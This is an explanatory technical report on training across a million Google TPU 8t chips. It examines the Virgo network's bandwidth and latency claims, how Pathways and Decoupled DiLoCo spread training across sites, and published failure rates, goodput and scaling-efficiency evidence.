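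News reports added to the confusion. Tom's Hardware printed the figure as 47 petabytes per second (PB/s) instead of 47 petabits, which is about 5.9 petabytes. A byte is eight bits, so the printed figure is eight times too high. It would give every chip about 2,800 gigabits per second, seven times what its reported connection can carry. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote "bi-directional" bandwidth instead of "bi-sectional". The number probably does include both directions, but the terms aren't interchangeable, because a bisection figure can count one direction or both.

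### What the gains over the earlier network leave out

Google says Virgo gives each TPU 8t up to four times the bandwidth of the previous generation, which matches the increase from Ironwood's 100 gigabits per second to 400. SiliconANGLE overstates this as "more than four times". Gupta and Mugazambi call the figure "raw" bandwidth, meaning the speed of the connection before losses from congestion or overhead.

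The chips have also become faster, so they produce data for exchange more quickly. TPU 8t's peak speed in 4-bit calculations is 2.7 times Ironwood's peak in 8-bit calculations. Using those peaks, bandwidth per unit of peak speed has grown by a factor of about 1.5. If TPU 8t runs 8-bit calculations at half its 4-bit speed, the factor for 8-bit training is about 2.9.

A network four times as fast would speed up training by less than four times. According to XPU.pub, training can spend 30% of its run time transferring data. If all of those transfers used the scale-out network and took a quarter of the time, the run would take 77.5% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The gain would be smaller if some of the transfers used ICI, or if the software already overlapped some of them with calculation.

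Google also claims a 40% cut in "unloaded" fabric latency, the time a message takes to cross the network when there is no other traffic. Removing a layer of switches is an obvious way to reduce it. The figure excludes time spent in queues, which form regularly during training because the chips send messages at the same time. Google's posts don't give the latency in microseconds or any measurement under a training load.

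Unloaded latency is most useful for predicting the speed of small, urgent messages. In the example with 14 superpods, each chip needs about 8 milliseconds to send its updates at full speed. Making each of the 26 steps in that exchange 5 microseconds faster would save 0.13 milliseconds, or less than 2%. Bandwidth and congestion affect a transfer of that size much more.

The fabric's peak is about 1,700 exaflops, but a real model would use only part of that. StorageReview cites a cost estimate in which SemiAnalysis assumed that TPUs sustain 40% of their peak. At that rate, one Virgo fabric would sustain about 680 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. Training entirely in 8-bit numbers would run at about 340 exaflops if TPU 8t processes them at half the speed, before subtracting time lost to failures.

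## How can one training run span several sites?

A Virgo fabric links at most about 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data centre, so a run on a million chips needs at least eight fabrics and a way to connect them. Siman-Tov and Singh say that Jupiter provides this connection. The TPU racks connect to both Virgo and Jupiter, so data for another site can leave a rack through Jupiter, which passes it to Google's wide-area network.

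Google has adapted its wide-area network for AI. Koley and Singh write that the network has several parallel "shards", each with its own control system, which limits how far a fault can spread. Traffic on the network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025. They do not give the capacity between any two TPU sites, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a training run would need.

### What Pathways does

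Software has to start the right calculation on every chip and move the results between chips. JAX originally did this by running a copy of the same program on every host computer. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) explained that these copies could exchange data only over ICI, which confined a JAX program to one TPU pod.

Pathways puts one controller in charge of the whole run. A programmer writes a single program and asks for a number of "virtual" chips. Pathways then assigns physical chips to them, works out which data has to move where, and sends instructions to a scheduler in each "island". An island is a group of chips, such as a pod, with its own fast links. Data travels over ICI within an island and over the data-centre network between islands. The programmer does not have to write separate code for the two networks, which makes the cluster "logical".

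The schedulers have to put the calculations in the same order on every chip. A TPU cannot interrupt a calculation once it has started, so if two chips began two exchanges in opposite orders, each would wait for the other forever.

A central controller is also further from the chips than a program on the local host, so its instructions take longer to arrive. Pathways makes up for this by preparing later calculations before earlier ones have finished, which is possible because most TPU programs have inputs and outputs of known size. On 2,048 TPUs, Barham and colleagues found that calculations of 35 milliseconds or more completely hid the controller's overhead. Large training steps usually take longer than that, but a million chips is almost 500 times the number tested.

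Pathways also trained a model of 136 billion parameters on two islands of 1,024 TPU cores each. The cores first combined their updates within each island, and the islands then exchanged 1,030 gigabytes over the data-centre network. Together, the two islands reached about 97% of the speed of a single island of 2,048 cores. This shows that Pathways can join islands over a data-centre network with little loss of speed, but the test did not include long-distance links.

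### How Google divides the work

*Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its small open models, gives an example of the usual division. Google trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 16 pods of 256 chips each. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, each spread over 16 chips. The copies in a pod combined their updates over ICI, and the pods then combined theirs over the data-centre network, using Pathways. One Python process controlled all 4,096 chips.

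The same division works between sites. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres by splitting each copy of the model among the chips in a superpod and using data parallelism across superpods, according to *Gemini* (2023).

Distance is the main reason to keep the pieces of a model together. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and tensor parallelism requires several exchanges in every layer. For a model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, signal travel alone would add two seconds to every step at that distance. Data parallelism needs only one combined update per step.

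Pipeline parallelism lies between the two. Barham and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model on four islands of 32 cores each, and measured the same speed as on one island of 128 cores. Those islands, too, were connected by a data-centre network, where delays are far shorter than between distant sites.

### How much data the sites have to exchange

Suppose eight sites train a trillion-parameter model with data parallelism, and the 16-bit updates take up 2 terabytes, as in the earlier example with 14 superpods. The chips at each site first add up their updates, so only one sum per site has to cross the long-distance links. With the ring procedure, each site then sends 3.5 terabytes, in 14 transfers of 250 gigabytes.

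If a training step takes five seconds and the exchange can proceed in the background for all of that time, each site has to send:

3.5 terabytes × 8 bits ÷ 5 seconds = 5.6 terabits per second

Each site also has to receive data at the same rate, which is as much as 14 links of 400 gigabits per second can carry. Koley and Singh write that Google sells its cloud customers long-distance connections in units of 3.2 terabits per second. Two of these would be enough. With 125,000 chips at each site, the traffic comes to about 45 megabits per second per chip, roughly one nine-thousandth of a TPU 8t's connection speed to Virgo.

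The time light takes to travel between sites adds little to each step. If neighbouring sites are 1,000 kilometres apart, the 14 transfers take at least 14 × 5 = 70 milliseconds, or 1.4% of a five-second step.

In practice the sites would need more than 5.6 terabits per second, because ordinary data parallelism cannot overlap the whole exchange with calculation. The first updates become available only partway through a step, and the next step cannot begin until the combined result arrives. If none of the exchange overlapped with calculation, the same data would have to cross in a quarter of a second to lengthen each step by no more than 5%, which would require at least 112 terabits per second.

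The five-second step is also generous for a million chips. If they sustain 40% of their peak and run 8-bit calculations at half their 4-bit speed, as in the earlier estimate for one fabric, they would process about 2.1 billion tokens in five seconds with a trillion-parameter model. The tokens processed between two updates form a batch, and above a "critical" size, adding more tokens does little to improve the update. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates from published research to a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens, about 200 times the size of the ten-trillion-token example at the start. Smaller datasets have smaller critical batches. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used at most 63 million tokens per batch.

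A smaller batch makes each step shorter but leaves the update the same size. With 63 million tokens per batch, a million chips would finish a step in about 0.15 seconds, and each site would have to send about 190 terabits per second. The 70 milliseconds of signal delay would take up almost half of the step. A larger model does not reduce the bandwidth needed, because its updates grow in proportion to its calculations. Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth, because each token passes through only some of the parameters but the sites have to exchange updates for nearly all of them.

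Epoch AI, a research group, judged ordinary data parallelism feasible even in a much larger case. It imagined 23 sites in the eastern United States on a network 4,800 kilometres long, using 10 gigawatts of power to train a model of 72 trillion parameters. Neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second in each direction to add no more than 5% to the training time. Epoch AI estimated that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

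The estimate suggests that money can solve the problem of distance, at least for a company that can lay its own fibre. But long links also require permits in several states and add places where a run can fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to fill single large campuses first and spread a run over several sites only when they cannot get enough power in one place.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

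Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has developed a way to train a model across sites connected by much slower links. In DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites compare results. The idea comes from federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer.

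Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the method with two optimisers, the rules that turn measured errors into changes in the parameters. Each site, or "learner", uses an inner optimiser at every step, usually AdamW, a standard choice for language models. After H steps, an outer optimiser combines what the learners have done. If θ stands for the parameters and M for the number of learners, the procedure is:

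change made by learner m: Δₘ(t) = θₘ(t − H) − θₘ(t)

average change: Δ(t) = [Δ₁(t) + … + Δ_M(t)] / M

new shared parameters: θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t − H), Δ(t))

If two learners start with a parameter at 1.00 and separately train it to 0.90 and 0.80, they have lowered it by 0.10 and 0.20, an average of 0.15. The simplest outer optimiser subtracts this average from the old value and gives both learners 0.85, the plain average of their results. DiLoCo's outer optimiser has momentum, so it also carries forward part of the changes from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, the new value will be lower than 0.85. In the original DiLoCo research, momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

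The learners' copies drift apart between exchanges, so DiLoCo does not produce the same model as data parallelism would. The two methods would be equivalent with plain gradient descent, plain averaging and an exchange after every step. With more steps between exchanges, each learner works for longer from parameters the others do not share. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation, because communicating less often reduces the quality of the combined update.

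### How fragments spread the traffic out

Exchanging results every 24 steps reduces average traffic by a factor of 24, but in the trillion-parameter example each site still has to send 3.5 terabytes at each exchange. Either the links are fast enough to send this quickly and sit idle between exchanges, or the chips have to wait for the transfer to finish.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them in turn. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the learners exchange one fragment at each step, so each fragment is still exchanged only once every 24 steps, but the links carry a steady flow of data. Learners also continue training while a fragment is in transit and insert the result a step or two later.

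In the example, each fragment is 2,000 ÷ 24, or about 83 gigabytes. The ring procedure requires each site to send 1.75 times that amount, about 146 gigabytes, during every five-second step. That is a rate of 233 gigabits per second. Shortening the numbers from 16 bits to 4 reduces the rate to 58 gigabits per second.

| Method | Each site sends | Rate with five-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16-bit updates | 3,500 GB every step | 5,600 Gb/s |
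| DiLoCo, whole model at once | 3,500 GB every 24th step | 5,600 Gb/s during that step |
| One of 24 fragments per step, 16-bit | 146 GB every step | 233 Gb/s |
| One of 24 fragments per step, 4-bit | 36 GB every step | 58 Gb/s |

Even the 16-bit version would need less bandwidth for a whole site than a single TPU 8t has on Virgo. In the harder case, with batches of 63 million tokens, the fragments would reduce the required bandwidth from 190 terabits per second to about 8, or to about 2 with 4-bit numbers.

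The calculation assumes fragments of equal size. Douillard and colleagues pack the model's tensors (its blocks of parameters) into fragments as evenly as they can, but the table that translates tokens into numbers has its own fragment, which is much larger than the others. Traffic would therefore peak when that fragment was sent.

The 4-bit numbers did little harm in their test on a model with 2 billion parameters. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by 0.09%. Its average score on text benchmarks barely changed, but its vision average fell from 36.6 to 34.4. With 2-bit numbers the loss rose by 32%, so going below 4 bits with numbers of this simple kind offers little further gain.

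### How Decoupled DiLoCo removes the waiting

Streaming DiLoCo still synchronizes the learners, so one slow site delays all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, lets the learners run at their own speeds. A separate program called the syncer keeps the shared version of the model and merges the learners' results. It runs on ordinary processors and has one part for each learner. If each part is at the same site as its learner, only the exchanges between the parts have to cross the long-distance links.

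A round for one fragment works as follows:

1. Every learner trains on its own data and reports its progress to the syncer after each step, without waiting for a reply.
2. When the fragment's turn comes, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer for slower learners. This is the grace window.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and gives each one a weight according to the work it has done.
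5. It merges the changes, applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to the learners.
6. Each learner replaces its own version of the fragment and continues training.

A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed since its last update of the fragment, multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that has processed half as many tokens as another in the same number of steps therefore gets a quarter of the weight.

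The syncer calculates the grace window from time that would otherwise be wasted. In the experiments, each exchange has to finish within two training steps, which is ten seconds if each step takes five. If the quorum takes four seconds to assemble and the merge takes three, three seconds remain, and the syncer can use part of that time to wait for more learners.

This short wait made a large difference in a test with eight learners on two types of TPU that ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, they worked all the time, but the syncer was usually merging the work of a single learner, and the model got worse, with its vision average falling from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the average back to 37.0 and still kept the chips working all the time.

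Douillard and colleagues also changed the merge because they found that the learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged. The average of eight such changes of equal length is only about 35% as long as each one. For most of the model, the researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately, so that the size of the update does not depend on the number of learners. With 16 learners, this raised the text average from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision average from 28.2 to 33.6.

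Decoupled DiLoCo runs on Pathways, which used a single controller in 2022. Decoupled DiLoCo instead gives each learner its own Pathways client, the program that issues the learner's instructions, because a single client could become a bottleneck. The learners are also independent, so if one fails, the others can continue. The paper simulates this for up to 2.4 million chips.

### What the tests found

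The best-known bandwidth figures come from a simulation. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, puts the bandwidth needed across eight data centres at 198 gigabits per second for data parallelism and 0.84 for the new method. According to the paper, this is the bandwidth needed to keep the chips calculating 95% of the time when training a model of 5 billion parameters with one-second steps.

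The lower figure also depends on 4-bit updates. With 16-bit updates, the new method needs 3.3 gigabits per second, about one-sixtieth of what data parallelism needs. Sending one fragment in 24 accounts for a factor of 24 in the advertised 236-fold saving, and using 4 bits instead of 16 accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of about 2.5 presumably comes from the simulation's assumptions about how much of each exchange can overlap with calculation.

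In a real long-distance test, the researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Douillard puts the bandwidth between them at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each step took about as long as it did with all eight learners in one data centre, and the run was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation.

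That speed-up is a poor guide to what Google could achieve with a proper network. Douillard and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because they made no effort to secure more than the minimum bandwidth, whereas a company would do so before a large run. At 5 gigabits per second, data parallelism would need more than a minute to exchange the updates of a 12-billion-parameter model once, so it was bound to compare badly. The test does show that Decoupled DiLoCo works between real, distant sites over connections too slow for ordinary training.

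To test whether the resulting models were as good, the researchers trained customised versions of Gemma 4, Google's open model, with both methods and compared their average benchmark scores. The Decoupled DiLoCo runs used eight learners.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallelism | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
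| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The text scores are close throughout. Decoupled DiLoCo scores slightly lower on vision in the three shorter runs and higher in the longest one. It also performs comparably on mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

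The results were more mixed after post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The researchers gave the same post-training to 5-billion-parameter models that had been trained on a trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6 and the data-parallel model 21.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 and the data-parallel model 23.8. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest that chance plays a considerable part, so the lower MMLU-Pro score is more a reason for further tests than proof of a defect.

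Size is the bigger uncertainty. A trillion-parameter model is more than 100 times as large as the largest in the table, and the researchers ran their experiments on thousands of chips at most and only simulated larger numbers. They report that the method compares better with data parallelism as models grow, which is encouraging for large runs. The number of learners may limit scale, since quality fell slightly with 16. A million-chip cluster with one learner in each of eight Virgo fabrics would have only eight learners, but each would have to synchronize about 125,000 chips.

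### Which method Google uses

Google has not said which method its million-chip design uses. Vahdat and Lohmeyer credit Pathways and JAX, as do Gupta and Mugazambi, but neither pair names a training algorithm. Pathways can run both ordinary data parallelism and Decoupled DiLoCo, so its use doesn't show which method Google chose.

Google appears to have used ordinary data parallelism. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training on several 8,960-chip pods across multiple data centres. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a later model, lists TPUs and JAX, which would fit either method.

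Douillard announced Decoupled DiLoCo on 23 April, one day after Google presented TPU 8t, but the announcement does not mention the new chip or say that Gemini uses the method. In it, Douillard described tightly synchronised training as highly effective for today's best models and wrote that Google is "exploring diverse approaches" for future ones. Three months later, Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, still described the method as research, aimed at using idle chips across Google's data centres.

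In the paper's simulation of that use, four learners trained throughout, and up to 12 more joined for part of the run, as they might at night when fewer people use AI services. For the same total computation, the extra learners reduced the training time to 62% of the original with Decoupled DiLoCo and to 80% with data parallelism.

The meaning of "near-linear scaling" for a million chips would depend on the training method. With synchronous data parallelism, splitting a given batch over more sites leaves the training calculation essentially unchanged, so tokens processed per second is a fair measure of progress. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the chips could process tokens at nearly full speed while the model learned less from each one, so a scaling curve would have to show model quality as well as chip speed.

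## How can a million-chip run survive constant hardware failures?

When chips train in step, one failure stops them all, because the others have to wait for the failed chip's part of the all-reduce. Vahdat told reporters at the April conference that "if any one chip fails, computation stops", according to TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, notes that a straggler, or slow chip, holds up the rest in the same way but is harder to find because it keeps working. A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. The all-reduce then spreads the errors to every copy of the model.

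### How often a large cluster fails

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives a simple formula for the average time between failures:

time between failures in the cluster = time between interruptions per chip ÷ number of chips

If a fault in each chip or the equipment around it interrupts the run once a year, a superpod of 9,600 chips has an interruption every 55 minutes, and a million-chip cluster has one every 32 seconds. This calculation assumes that the failure rate per chip is the same in large and small clusters.

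The damage also depends on how long each failure stops the work. Engineers measure this with goodput, the share of a cluster's allocated time that it spends on useful training steps. In an example from Jouppi and colleagues, a system that spends 10% of its time recovering from failures has a goodput of 90%. Goodput doesn't measure how fast the chips calculate, so a cluster running at 40% of its peak rate can still have a goodput of 97%.

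The table shows the most time each failure can take, from noticing it to repeating the lost steps, for the cluster to reach 97%, Google's target for TPU 8t. The figures are based on the assumptions that each chip has one interruption per year and that every failure stops the whole cluster.

| Chips | Average time between failures | Loss per failure that allows 97% goodput |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 (one superpod) | 55 minutes | about 100 seconds |
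| 134,400 (one Virgo fabric) | 4 minutes | about 7 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | about 1 second |

Google's earlier method would be far too slow for the larger clusters. According to *Gemini 2.5*, a job that had to wait for healthy replacement machines lost ten minutes or more. With delays that long, a superpod would lose about 18% of its time, and a Virgo fabric would usually have another failure before it recovered from the first.

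### What the 97% target refers to

Vahdat wrote in April that TPU 8t is "engineered to target over 97%" goodput. He did not give a cluster size or a measurement. The same passage uses the phrase "across tens of thousands of chips", but only to describe the monitoring system. Gupta and Mugazambi, who give the 134,000-chip and million-chip figures, give no goodput figure for either.

Other large runs suggest that 97% is realistic for a single superpod. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept 9,600 GPUs training effectively 97% of the time for three months. Google's own percentage has fallen as its runs have grown. Jouppi and colleagues report 97% for the first Gemini models on TPU v4 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which was trained on several pods of 8,960 chips.

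These percentages also depend on what counts as useful. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the chips were computing 93.4% of the time, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats that engineers needed to investigate problems with the model. Excluding those repeats lowers the figure to about 89%. Google has not said whether its target for TPU 8t counts such repeats as useful.

### How Google limits the damage

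Some faults, such as a broken ICI link, need not stop a job. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google routed data around unavailable links on TPU v4. A message normally travels along one axis of the torus at a time, in a fixed order. If a link on its path is down, the message first takes one hop in another direction, then continues in the usual order along a parallel row. These detours crowd the neighbouring links. In tests on nine workloads, they lengthened training steps by 0.5% to 8.6%, with a 2.6% increase for a large language model. Google used the detours when an optical circuit switch failed, but moved jobs to spare hardware when a machine or a link failed.

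The optical switches bring in spare hardware one 64-chip block at a time. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, write that one failed chip or link makes a whole block unfit for a large job, although smaller jobs can still use the chips that work. They calculate that an Ironwood superpod has at least 130 of its 144 blocks fully working for 95% of the month, which gives a large job 8,320 of the 9,216 chips. For 99% of the month, it has at least 125 blocks fully working.

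Vasudev and Pichika call this approach the blueprint for the eighth generation but don't give figures for TPU 8t. If the same share of its blocks were available, a million working chips would take about 116 superpods, compared with 104 if every chip worked. Even then, about six of the 116 would be below the expected level at any moment, so a job of that size needs a way to continue with fewer chips than planned.

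Google uses the term elasticity for the ability to keep training when hardware fails. When a chip failed during the Gemini 2.5 run, Pathways removed the affected slice and continued with the others, at about 97% of full speed, until the slice recovered. Each reconfiguration took tens of seconds. Elasticity rarely failed, but those failures accounted for about half of the time the run lost. *Gemini* explains that Google had already sped up recovery for the first Gemini models by keeping several copies of the model's state in the chips' memory, so the system could restore the state from an intact copy after a failure.

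Virgo's separate planes help contain faults in the network between superpods. Siman-Tov and Singh add that Google monitors the network at intervals of less than a millisecond and automatically detects stragglers and hangs (machines that have stopped responding). They don't explain how the detection works, but Meta describes a comparable tool in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). It collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. If the job has stopped, the tool identifies which exchange the other GPUs are waiting for and which GPU has failed to join it. If the job is only slow, the tool looks for the GPU that spends the least time in exchanges, which is usually the straggler because it arrives last and never has to wait. The engineers tested the tool on hung jobs by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures,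 and it identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

During the Gemini 2.5 run, the system checked for wrong numbers by immediately repeating any step with suspicious results and comparing the chips' intermediate values. A healthy chip gives exactly the same answer both times. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, or about one step in 6,700. It could identify a faulty chip within minutes, whereas on earlier runs this could take many hours. Ironwood also has a circuit that repeats a random sample of calculations whenever part of the chip is idle. Jouppi and colleagues report that this circuit has found defective chips that every other test missed.

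### What the failure simulation found

Google has not published a test of these measures on a million chips. The closest evidence is the simulation in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper, which compares ordinary data parallelism with training by separate learners.

The simulation models hardware problems with five quantities: each chip's time between interruptions, the number of chips, the variation in their speed, the time needed to remove or restore a slice, and the time a failed chip takes to return. It generates failures at random and records them on a "tape" of events. Each failure removes the chip's whole slice, which returns after a random delay.

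The table gives the goodput for one interruption per chip per year, with tens of seconds for each reconfiguration.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, no elasticity | 72% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism with elasticity | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 learners | 94% | 88% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
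| Decoupled, 4 learners | 96% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

With eight learners, each failure interrupts only an eighth of the cluster. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a system with M learners has about the same goodput as a single synchronised group with M times fewer chips. For example, eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total reach 88% goodput, the same as elastic data parallelism with 150,000 chips.

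With eight learners and 1.2 million chips, the paper reports 100% uptime, meaning that some part of the cluster was training essentially all the time. The cluster could still lose 12% of its capacity at that uptime. Even with 16 learners, goodput is below 97% at this size.

Google DeepMind's public announcement makes the gain look larger. The chart in Douillard's post compares 88% goodput for the new method with 27% for data parallelism and leaves out the 58% that data parallelism reaches with elasticity. Google had already used elasticity to train Gemini 2.5, so 58% is the fairer baseline. The new method does about 1.5 times as much useful work as that baseline, and 3.3 times as much as the one in the chart. The caption does say that the goodput figures come from simulated runs.

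Even 27% is a generous estimate of goodput without elasticity. With 1.2 million chips, a failure occurs after every 26 seconds of training, so a goodput of 27% means that each failure wastes only about 70 seconds. If each one took the ten minutes that *Gemini 2.5* gives for a restart, goodput would be about 4%.

The researchers also trained real models under the simulated failures, using about a thousand chips. When a simulated failure removed a slice, they cut that step's training data by the same proportion. With failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight learners and 69.7 with elastic data parallelism. On vision benchmarks, the averages were 58.6 and 59.4. Without failures, both methods scored within about a point of these results, so losing and regaining slices did little harm to what the models learned.

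These experiments could not test whether the software and network of a million-chip cluster would recover in tens of seconds. The goodput table assumes that all chips run at a constant speed, so it leaves out stragglers. It also assumes that chips fail at random, whereas a power cut could stop a whole building at once. The failure rate of one interruption per chip per year is another assumption, which the paper calls "aggressive", meaning deliberately high.

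### How often chips really fail

Published records can help check that rate. Multiplying the number of chips by the length of a run in years, then dividing by the number of interruptions, gives the average working time per interruption in chip-years.

Meta's Llama 3 training run, the best-known case, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one for every 5.8 GPU-years. Hardware was the confirmed or suspected cause of about 78% of them. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on effective training, and engineers had to make significant repairs by hand only three times.

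Salpekar and colleagues provide newer figures from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 9.5 GPU-years. For 100,000 GPUs, they report a failure every 18 minutes, or one per 3.4 GPU-years. The rate per GPU was almost three times as high in the larger cluster, which suggests that the formula's assumption of a constant rate may be too optimistic for very large systems.

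One Meta figure is close to the simulation's assumption. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or one failure every 0.9 GPU-years.

The evidence on TPUs is mixed. Zu and colleagues found that 0.08% of TPU v4 machines failed each day. Each machine has four chips, so this is one machine failure per 14 chip-years, but the figure leaves out software faults and broken cables. The Gemini 2.5 run had hardware interruptions several times an hour on several pods. At one interruption per chip per year, a pod of 8,960 chips would have about one an hour, so Google's description roughly fits the assumed rate. A precise estimate isn't possible because Google doesn't give the exact number of pods or interruptions.

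| Record | Chip-years per interruption | Time between failures for a million chips at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1,024-GPU jobs | 0.9 | 29 seconds |
| Google DeepMind's assumption | 1 | 32 seconds |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 3.4 | 1.8 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 5.8 | 3 minutes |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 9.5 | 5 minutes |
| Google, TPU v4 (machine failures only) | 14 | 7 minutes |

Most of these rates are well below the assumed one, so the assumption is fairly described as "aggressive", though it isn't absurd. No comparable record exists for TPU 8t, and new hardware can have new faults. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, for example, a firmware bug in storage drives contributed to a previously negligible type of failure.

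### Why recovery time matters as much

Meta's larger cluster also took longer to recover. Connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart took up to ten minutes, and with a failure every 18 minutes, that left only eight minutes in each cycle for training. The effective training time was therefore 44%, compared with 95% to 97% on 32,000 GPUs.

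Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into replicas that can fail separately, each with a full copy of the model. The replicas still sum their updates after every step, but if one fails, the others continue without it. To rejoin, the failed replica copies the current model from a healthy one and contributes zeros to that step's sum. It then applies the sum and reaches the same state as the others, which don't have to wait for it to catch up.

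Salpekar and colleagues tested this once at full size, with 98,000 GPUs in 12 replicas spread over four buildings. After they shut down one replica, the system continued with the other 11 and later took the twelfth back. They put the total stall at three minutes. With that stall, each 18-minute cycle would include eight minutes of training with all 12 replicas and seven with 11, for an effective training time of 80%.

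That result is calculated from a single test and seems to assume two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at that scale. The measured pauses were about three minutes when the replica failed and another 100 seconds when it returned, which would make the effective time about 72%. Half of the avoidable delay came from a system that smooths out sudden changes in power use, which reacted when all 98,000 GPUs stopped at once. The rest came from a software bug.

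Another approach is to duplicate some of the work so that a failure destroys nothing essential. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for up to 600,000 GPUs. The method gives the same pieces of training data to several groups of machines and changes the order of the work when one group fails. It cut training time by 40% to 50% compared with traditional replication, but required two to three times as much computation as a run without copies.

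### What changes if chips fail less often

Goodput depends mainly on how recovery time compares with the time between failures. If each chip fails once every 3.4 years, as in Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, a million chips fail about as often as 290,000 do in the simulation. At 300,000 simulated chips, goodput is 80% with elastic data parallelism and 96% with eight learners. If each chip instead fails once every 6.7 years, a rate between those of Meta's Llama 3 and 32,000-GPU runs, a million chips correspond to 150,000 simulated chips, and goodput rises to 88% and 98%, respectively.

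Decoupled training's advantage at these rates is therefore 10 to 16 percentage points instead of 30. Synchronous training on a million chips would waste a good deal of time but would still make progress.

A million-chip run would have trouble reaching 97% even if each failure stopped all the chips for only 30 seconds, because failures would have to be at least 1,000 seconds apart. Each chip could then interrupt the run only once in 32 years on average, more than twice as long as in the best of these records. If the run were split into eight separate learners of 125,000 chips each, one interruption per chip every four years would be acceptable, and several of the records meet that standard.

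Both estimates depend on recovery in tens of seconds, which Google has reported for several pods but not for a million chips. At the failure rate of Meta's largest cluster, a million chips would have a failure every 108 seconds, so a three-minute stall like Meta's would last longer than the time between failures.

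## What evidence is there that scaling is near-linear?

A cluster can lose speed even when nothing breaks. As it grows, its chips may spend more of each training step exchanging data or waiting for the slowest one. Engineers measure this loss as scaling efficiency:

scaling efficiency = speed of N units ÷ (N × speed of one unit)

A unit can be a chip, a superpod or a whole data centre. If eight superpods together process seven times as many tokens per second as one superpod, their scaling efficiency is 7 ÷ 8, or 87.5%.

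Small efficiency losses compound as a cluster grows. Going from one TPU 8t superpod to a million chips takes 6.7 doublings. A cluster that kept 95% of its efficiency at each doubling would finish with about 71% (0.95^6.7). To finish with 90%, it would have to keep 98.4% at each doubling. Google has not said what percentage it counts as near-linear, or what starting unit it measures from.

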